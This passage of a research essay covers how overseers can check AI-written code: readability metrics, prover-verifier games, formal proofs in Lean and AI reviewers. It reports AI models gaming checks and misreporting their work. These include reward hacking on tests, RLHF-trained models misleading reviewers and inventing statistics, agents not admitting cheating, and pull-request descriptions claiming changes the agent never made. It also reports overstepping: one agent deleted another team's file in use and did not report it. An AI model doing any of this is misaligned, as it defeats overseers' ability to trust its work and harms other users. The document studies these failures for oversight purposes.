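Improving one measure can also worsen another. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which agents' attempts to improve readability often lowered traditional measures of code quality. In another study it cites, GPT-4o removed signs of poor design but made the code less readable.

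### Measuring legibility with LINT

Developers who generate thousands of programs can't test each one on human readers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposed a less laborious substitute called the LINT score, designed for programs that choose actions, such as moves in a game. Other researchers had usually just presented such programs and claimed that people could interpret them.

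*LINT* (Bashir, 2024) gives the example of a program that drives a racing car. Its two branches both use the constants 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, and differ only in another constant, apparently a target for engine speed, which is 0.44 in one branch and 0.40 in the other. The first branch applies when the latest reading of the car's position on the track is within 0.001 of zero. A reader can work out that condition, but nothing in the program explains the 48.79.

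Bashir and colleagues calculate the LINT score in four steps, with GPT-4 doing the first three:

1. One copy of the model reads the program and explains it in ordinary language. It may mention numbers but must not use programming jargon or go through the code line by line.
2. A second copy looks for jargon in the explanation. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new one.
3. A third copy, which hasn't seen the program, tries to rebuild it from the explanation. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
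4. Ordinary software runs the original and the rebuilt program and measures how alike they behave, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a set of *n* programs, the score is the average

LINT = (1/*n*) Σ *B*(*p*, *R*(*E*(*p*)))

where *E* explains a program *p*, *R* rebuilds it from the explanation, and *B* compares how the two programs behave. The idea is that if a program's behaviour survives a trip through ordinary language, somebody could have understood it.

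The researchers first tried this on ten plain C programs for familiar tasks, such as calculating factorials and playing tic-tac-toe, and on obfuscated programs for the same tasks, all of which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the plain programs and none of the obfuscated ones.

They then took 20 machine-written programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, and added lines that had no effect on how they played.

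| Version | Share of actions that matched | Share of match results that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| 10 useless lines added | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| 23 useless lines added | 0.732 | 0.490 |

A different program picked at random from the same collection matched 73.3% of the original's actions. So with 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs matched the originals' actions no better than a randomly picked program did.

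### Whether LINT tracks human understanding

No human readers took part in these tests, and Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They assumed that obfuscated code is harder for people to interpret, which is reasonable for prize-winning examples. But an overseer rarely has to tell ordinary code from deliberately unreadable code. The score would be more useful if it could identify which of two ordinary programs people find harder to understand.

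The score also depends on which programs the model can recognise. If GPT-4 recognises a factorial program, the explanation "it calculates factorials" is enough to rebuild it, even if the code is awkward. A stronger model might also recognise some of the prize-winning programs, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to understand.

The LINT score could mislead in both directions for FunSearch's packing rules. Specialists couldn't understand the short rule from its code, but it might score close to 1 because one model could describe its arithmetic and another could rebuild it exactly from that description. The longer rule, which the specialists did understand, might score lower because of its ten useless lines. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because if a model trained on a lot of text can't explain a program, most people probably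 can't understand it either.

Other researchers start from human judgements. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a readability score tested on 1,100 code snippets that people had rated, and on code deliberately made less readable. This keeps the score closer to human judgement, but ratings measure only how readable code seems to people, not how well they understand it.

Models have had mixed results as judges. According to *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the best AI judges predicted which of two pieces of code a developer would prefer only 6–18% better than chance. For code completions in an open file, they gave too little weight to readability. But *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on AI-written descriptions of code, includes a study in which AI and human scores correlated at 0.590 to 0.839. Models may be better at judging descriptions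 of code than the code itself.

### Training a model to be checkable

Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a training target, because the model that writes the explanations could learn to ignore the rules and pass on the program in a form people can't read. Models could also exploit simpler measures. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) defines readable code as code with many comments, good names and few branches, and steers models towards it. A model could meet much of that definition by adding uninformative comments. In the student experiment with the web game, people tended to understand heavily commented files less well.

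*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 124 studies, describes models that were trained only for code quality and produced empty programs or nothing but comments, which got excellent quality scores. The review found no well-documented study that had trained a model with a readability reward and then measured readability independently.

Most training rewards code that works. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) found that methods for turning plain-language requests into programs do this. The best evidence on how such training affects legibility comes from mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually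 became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model that writes solutions, called the prover, and a much smaller one that judges them, called the verifier. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds and learns to tell them apart.
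2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training for the next round.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality. If the verifier accepted any solution with neat numbered steps, the sneaky prover would write wrong solutions in that format, and the verifier would have to learn to check whether the steps are correct. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that pass that check.

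People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later in training, although only the small model had done the judging during training. When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant improvement in people's accuracy, though they describe that test as a pilot with design flaws.

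The verifier also had to be the right size. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute, but worked badly when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover or the same size.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the tax because the model had to use the same text to work out the solution and to explain it to the reader. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

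Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to turn its finished solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game answered 22.3% correctly.

The legibility tax almost disappeared, though the experiment used small, older models. Kim and Lee saw the solutions become shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more reliably. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and a faithful translator preserves those wrong answers, so a reader would still have to find the mistakes.

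Code would be harder to translate than maths. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the problem of legibility with a sorting program, but their experiments were all in maths, where a translation is faithful if it reaches the same final answer. A translated program has to match the original on every input. A company that runs the readable translation may lose the speed that made the original attractive. If it runs the original instead, the overseer has read a different program and needs separate evidence that the two do the same thing.

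### Rewarding approval

A developer could leave the definition of clarity to people and reward a model whenever reviewers approve its code. The model might then learn to win approval for code that doesn't work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this danger. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training models on human judgements.)

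The researchers first found that people checked each program by writing two or three simple tests. As an easy stand-in for people's approval, the researchers therefore rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Ten students who knew Python then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests.

After the model's training, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct had barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, students accepted 29.6% of its programs before and 47.9% afterwards. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

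Training made the incorrect programs harder to read, not more persuasive. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the student's first test and its mistake was easy to find.

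Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about long texts. These models learned to persuade people by inventing statistics and making more consistent arguments for wrong answers. A model rewarded for writing code explanations that people like could likewise learn to write explanations that are persuasive but wrong.

When the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. This is compatible with the finding that training for correctness alone made maths solutions harder to check. Such training doesn't reward clarity, so clarity can deteriorate by accident, whereas rewarding a model for passing a weak check directly reinforces the errors that the check misses.

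The coding model was small by current standards and the reviewers were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional reviewers and the agents they use now. Training on what people like is still tempting, though. *DPO-F+* (2025) describes a method for training a model's feedback on code repairs to match developers' preferences. The paper reports tests of the feedback with AI judges and, on easier tasks, with people, but cautions that AI judging doesn't directly measure the effect on comprehension.

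### Whether an explanation matches the code

An agent can explain its code instead of simplifying it. Such explanations used to be unreliable even for short programs. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites an early evaluation in which OpenAI's first Codex model explained code correctly 67.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since, but a reader still needs a way to notice a wrong explanation.

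In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their software flagged 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The true figure is probably somewhat higher. In a sample that people had labelled, 74% of the flagged pull requests were real mismatches, and the software found only 55% of all the real ones. If those rates held throughout, there would be about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. The software compared, for example, the length of the description with the size of the change, and the kinds of file mentioned with the kinds changed. It could not tell whether a sentence about the program's logic was correct.

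People sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45% of them, the most common type, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes. Reviewers seem to have noticed many of the clear mismatches, since projects accepted 28% of those pull requests and 80% of the others. Some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

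When an AI agent describes its changes to code, an omission is more dangerous than a false claim. A reviewer who can't find a promised change will realise that something is wrong, but has no reason to look for a change that the description never mentions. Software can help by listing every file and function the agent changed and marking those missing from its description.

Explanations of what code does are easier to check than explanations of why the agent wrote it that way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses a growing body of research that questions whether models' accounts of their own decisions are faithful, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable. An overseer can avoid much of that dispute by asking what the code does, because the answer can be checked against the code however the model came to write it.

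*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing models' explanations of their own behaviour by whether they help an observer predict that behaviour on related inputs. This test also works well for code. A reader can use an explanation of a program to predict what it will do in an unusual case, such as a sale with no exchange rate, and then run the program to check.

The LINT procedure can automate part of this. Suppose an agent says the function `avg` calculates the average of two numbers, but it returns their sum. A second model would rebuild the function from that description as (*a* + *b*)/2. For the inputs 2 and 4, the rebuilt version gives 3 and the original gives 6, so the explanation must be wrong or incomplete. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) takes a related approach and links claims in an explanation to programs that can check them, such as a proof assistant.

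### What legibility costs

The performance lost to legibility is the gap between the best program for a job and the best one that a person can follow. Nobody can be sure of having found either program, so researchers can compare only the best ones found so far. The measured gap may shrink when somebody finds a better readable program.

| Task | Best result | Best legible result | Evidence of legibility |
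|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Kirchner and colleagues | about 80% correct | about 60% correct | People judged solutions in 45 seconds |
| School maths with a translator, Kim and Lee | 57.0% correct | 56.9% correct | A small model judged solutions |
| Packing items into bins | FunSearch's two rules | Simpler rules that did 0.71% and 0.12% better | The specialists who wrote them understood them |

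Only the last row concerns code, and there the more readable version performed better. Google's scheduling function also lost no performance by being readable. But both examples involve only a few lines of code, and researchers couldn't rule out a better program that was unreadable.

There is much less evidence about larger programs and code tuned for speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that only 15 of its 124 studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. None of the studies of efficiency measured readability, so they don't show how much harder the code became to read as it got faster.

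How much legible code slows a program also depends on where the illegible code is. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 90 of them in one routine of 50 lines, while the other 5,000 lines take 10 seconds. If legible versions of those 5,000 lines are 20% slower, the program takes 102 seconds. If instead a legible version of the routine takes twice as long, the program takes 190 seconds. A company could therefore require legible code for about 99% of this program, which would add two seconds, and decide separately whether saving 90 seconds justifies keeping 50 lines that nobody can explain.

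## Can tests and proofs take the place of reading?

A company that keeps a fast routine nobody can explain needs some other reason to believe it works. Engineers can test the routine on examples or prove that it meets a specification. Neither method requires anyone to understand the routine, but someone still has to choose the examples or write the specification.

### A sorting function

Suppose the routine sorts a list of numbers. A test runs it on one list, say 3, 1, 2, and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3. If the routine passes, the engineer knows what it does with that list. But there are 10²⁰ lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to test them all.

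Testers therefore try a sample, and a faulty program can pass even a large sample. Some sorting programs wrongly drop repeated numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. If a tester fills ten-number lists with random whole numbers up to a billion, only about one list in 22 million contains a repeat, so a million tests would probably miss the fault. A tester who thought to include a repeated number would find it at once.

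A proof can cover every list. Insertion sort starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, each just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is in order. Inserting a number this way keeps an ordered list in order and changes nothing except to add that number. So the list is in order after any number of insertions. A proof written for a proof assistant would need more detail.

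The harder part is deciding what to prove. "The output is in order" sounds right, but a program that returns an empty list every time meets that specification. Some stricter versions fail too:

| Specification | Faulty program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list | nothing |
| It is also as long as the input and uses only numbers from it | Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
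| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | Drops repeats | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None | – |

The last version says that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. In Lean it takes two lines:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧ List.Perm (sort xs) xs
```

The part before the ∧ ("and") means that the function's output is in order, and the part after it means that the output is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the original list. A reader who has a proof of this theorem can skip the function, however long it is. But they have to read these two lines much more carefully than any two lines of the function, because a mistake here could let through any of the programs in the table.

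Even the correct version of the specification covers only the function's output. A function that took a week to sort a hundred numbers would meet it. In most programming languages, so would a function that also sent a copy of the list to an outside server.

### Passing tests without doing the task

The program that drops repeats fails by accident, but a coding agent may also try to pass the tests without doing the task, as when Stoica's agent built a database that stored nothing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls this behaviour reward hacking and defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is hard to measure because both people and language models can miss a clever cheat. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

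Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It would have passed a test that measured only free space, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

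The best of these rates is low, but 25 scenarios can't establish how often the same model would cheat in a particular company's repository. Rates also vary widely with the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

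Telling an agent not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Much of the cheating was looking up published solutions, which a programmer might properly do at work. Overseers have more reason to worry about an agent reading the answer from the test system's files.

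Agents that share their work can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Lopopolo's agents copied poor patterns from their repository, and a trick for getting past the tests could spread through a codebase in the same way.

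Hidden tests make cheating harder, as do tests that check the output against a specification instead of a stored answer. For the sorting function, software can generate a new random list each time and check that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. An agent can't memorise the answers because the lists are new. But the random lists have to include awkward cases, such as repeats, and someone has to write the right specification.

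### The program that checks the proofs

A function that gives correct results only for the tested lists cannot be proved correct for all lists. An agent could still get credit for a false proof by proving a weaker theorem than the one requested, adding an assumption that supplies what it should have proved, or exploiting a fault in the program that checks the proof.

That program can be small. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel contains a few rules of logic and accepts a proof only if every step follows one of them, whether the proof came from a professor, an honest model or a dishonest one. Skalse wanted machine-written programs to share this property with mathematical proofs, and verified code comes much closer to having it than code that people only read.

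The kernel is still software, and AI has made its faults easier to find. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that his team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

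Careful users also run a second, independently written checker, but a week-old version of nanoda, the main such checker, accepted the false proof too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down too. But according to de Moura, the proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so the current version would have rejected it.

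*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a newer checker for Lean that Claude wrote and then proved free of contradictions under close human supervision. Another program, con-ron, does the same checks in the programming language Rust, in case a fault in the software that runs con-leche lets an error through. People must still trust Lean's original kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the proof's assumption that ordinary set theory is consistent.

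The tools around the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in how Lean splits up text to make a nonsensical proof appear with the blue ticks that mark a correct one. GPT-5.6 had helped find the bug during code review. But all these people were looking for faults. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

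An overseer can guard against all three kinds of cheating without reading the proof. They can specify the theorem in advance and use software to confirm that the agent proved exactly that theorem, use Lean to list every assumption, and run several checkers on the proof.

### What verification used to cost

Formal verification long took too much work for most software. The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. (A proof assistant's kernel is something different.) In the verification that Klein and colleagues described in 2009, proving that about 8,700 lines of C met their specification took about 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for every line of code.

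The verification took about 20 person-years, including around nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 2.2. Even without the reusable part, proving the kernel correct took about five times as much work as designing and writing it. A company might accept that much work for software that flies an aircraft, but not for an online shop, particularly if it had to repeat part of the work after every change.

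In 2025, models could do some of this work, but the results depended on the language. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in most of the proof, and on 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the steps. In *Verina*, another 2025 benchmark, the best general-purpose model proved fewer than 5% of the Lean programs correct on its first attempt. When asked to write specifications, it got only about half of them right.

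Those figures were soon out of date. In his March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that by February a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and proved the new version correct for every possible input. On one slide he described this as something that "was not expected to be possible yet". In April he presented Signal Shot, a more ambitious project that aims to verify both the messaging protocol of Signal, an app with more than 100 million users, and the Rust code that implements the protocol.

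Compression shows why tests remain useful after a proof. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would meet this specification, but a test comparing file sizes would show that it compresses nothing.

The remaining human work is harder to measure. Con-leche needed close supervision from an expert, and choosing a good specification for an operating system is a different skill from proving things about it. The most direct comparison would be to repeat seL4's verification with 2026 models and count the hours, but no published project has done this. Writing the proof used to take most of the effort, though, and the recent results in mathematics suggest that it now takes much less.

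### Computer-checked mathematics

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. He had announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. In 2024, a community project began writing out the proof in Lean, which its members expected to take years.

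In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version. Dozens of Claude agents had written it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher, such as which theorem to work on next. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At that rate, the agents would take about four hours to write as many lines as seL4's proof contains. Machine-written proofs may use more lines than human-written ones, so this comparison is a better measure of volume than of difficulty.

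Hardly anyone will read those 13 million lines, and for most purposes nobody needs to. Software confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which people had written and checked. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Its definitions of complicated objects can't weaken the result, because the final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If one of the agents had defined an elliptic curve wrongly, either the proof would have failed or the mistake would not have affected the conclusion.

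Such a proof gives people certainty more than insight. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who was leading the community project, praised the achievement but says we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages written by roughly 100 mathematicians. The company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

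This time the work did teach mathematicians something about the human proof. Most of the errors it exposed were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they had to work around a problem in the published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Expert readers had relied on that literature for decades. Proofs should be compared with reading as it actually happens, and in this case the computer was better at finding errors than human readers were.

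### What a Lean check leaves open

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. These withdrawals are only weak evidence that the Lean papers are more reliable, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code and all three could easily have come from that group by chance. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that Lean would normally reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps.

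Even then, the reader has to know what Lean accepted. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an essay from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, sets out four questions to ask about a machine-written proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them:

1. Does the Lean statement say what the accompanying text says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it use only the stated axioms?
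4. Does a second kernel agree?

A computer can answer the last three, although it may have to be a large one. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The first question usually needs a person. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one paper OpenAI claims a full proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a more recent result. In December OpenAI claimed in six papers to have disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to a separate build report,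 Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the theorem in that report doesn't cover this claim.

A statement can also contain a mistake that is easy to overlook. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but doesn't require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

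A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by using subtraction in place of an exact equation. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. A condition such as "the sum of the two primes minus the target is 0" therefore holds for 3 and 3 whenever the target is 6 or more, even if the target is 20. Six checkers accepted the proof. The proof was valid, but the theorem it proved wasn't Goldbach's conjecture. When Karazoupis tried 999,998 even targets, the primes 3 and 3 had the right sum for only one of them.

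The same distinction applies to the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of machine-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no family. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a real simple group, because then the claim that the list is complete would be false and the proof would have failed. But if a definition were too broad and let in groups that don't belong, completeness would be easier to prove.

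A formal proof may also fail to support the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They say the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI writing a proof that Lean must accept may repair or replace a faulty step without saying so. The theorem would then be proved, but the written proof could still contain the mistake. Software has the same problem. The proof about zlib covers the Lean version, so people who run the original C library can't rely on it unless someone also proves that the two behave alike.

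### Bugs in verified systems

A correct proof of the right theorem covers only part of a working system. In their 2017 paper *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

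Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. Suppose the sorting function has a correct proof, but the code that loads the list from a file stops after 1,000 entries. If the file contains 5,000 numbers, the program will output the first 1,000 in order and leave out the other 4,000. The proof still holds, because it covers only the list that the function received.

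Faults of this kind are fairly easy to find once someone knows where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In 2009, seL4's developers had listed what they assumed to be correct, including the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code. An overseer who receives a proof should ask for such a list, then spend their reading time on the unverified code on it. That is far less code than the whole system, although it may also grow quickly in a machine-written program.

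The proofs evidently prevented bugs in the parts they covered. The study can't show how many, because it didn't compare these systems with unverified ones, but finding no faults in three complicated protocols is encouraging.

### What nobody can specify yet

Some things people want are easy to state formally. Examples are "the program never orders more water than the reservoir holds" and "no customer can read another customer's file," as long as the program records which file belongs to whom. Others are hard to state formally, for several reasons.

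A property may depend on the world outside the program. To prove that a robot never injures anyone, engineers need a mathematical model of the robot, the room and the people in it, and the theorem will be about that model. If the model assumes that people move no faster than two metres a second, the proof does not cover a child who runs faster.

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that a proof would check. One developer challenged others to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph. Writing a formal specification for that function would be just as hard. A person understands "the output equals the number of palm trees", but a proof assistant needs a definition of a palm tree in terms of pixels. An overseer therefore has to test the function on photographs in which people have already counted the palm trees, and those tests cover only a sample of the possible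 photographs.

Skalse's wish that medical advice be truthful and unbiased is even harder to specify, because doctors can disagree about which advice is best. A specification could cover part of it, for example by requiring that two patients who differ only in surname get the same recommendation. Proving that an adviser meets this requirement would be valuable, but an adviser that told every patient to rest would also meet it.

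People may also forget a requirement. The agent that cleared the shared cache freed up space as requested, but no one had told it not to delete what others were using. That requirement is easy to formalise once someone thinks to write it down. Engineers can cover many forgotten requirements with a general rule, such as one that forbids an agent from changing any file not on an approved list.

### When AI writes the specification

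A short specification helps because a person can read it. If AI writes a specification as long as the program, the overseer may gain very little. The Xena Project mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The problem could be worse for business software. A payroll program consists largely of tax rules and exceptions, and a complete specification would have to include them all.

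Length alone is a poor guide to how long checking takes, though. The 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification theorem make up one in every 7,700 lines of the project. At 300 lines an hour, one person could read them in about 19 hours, but a specialist checking each definition against the literature might need several weeks. That is practical for a theorem that will last, but less so for a program whose requirements change every month.

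Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. An error in a shared definition could cause such damage, since every later theorem that uses the definition inherits the error. Libraries of machine-written specifications for software would carry the same risk.

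An overseer can check a long specification without reading it, for example by trying it on programs that are known to be wrong. If a specification for sorting accepts a program that always returns an empty list, the specification is too weak. An agent could produce hundreds of faulty programs, and people would need to look only at those that the specification accepted.

Another approach is to prove short consequences of the specification. For a payroll specification, one might prove, for example, that nobody's net pay exceeds their gross pay, or that a rise of one euro never reduces take-home pay by more than a euro. An accountant can judge such claims without knowing Lean. If one turns out to be false, the accountant will want to know whether the specification is wrong or the tax system really has that unexpected effect.

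The most effective remedy, where it is available, is to move the long specification inside the proof. In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem, millions of lines of intermediate statements lead to a one-line conclusion. Software can be built the same way. An agent might need 3,000 lines to specify how every part of a database stores and retrieves its records. If it also proves that a reader always gets back the last value written, an overseer who cares only about that property can read the short claim and leave the 3,000 lines to the kernel. No short claim covers everything payroll software must do, so somebody who knows the tax rules would still have to go through them one by one.

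## Can trust in the system that wrote the code take the place of reading?

A company that can't spare anyone to read those tax rules might have another AI model review them. Meta and Anthropic already use AI reviewers for much of their code. This works only if the review catches the mistakes made by the model that did the writing.

### AI reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer that OpenAI trained to criticise code, caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code. OpenAI now runs an AI reviewer on every pull request in its own repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared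 with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

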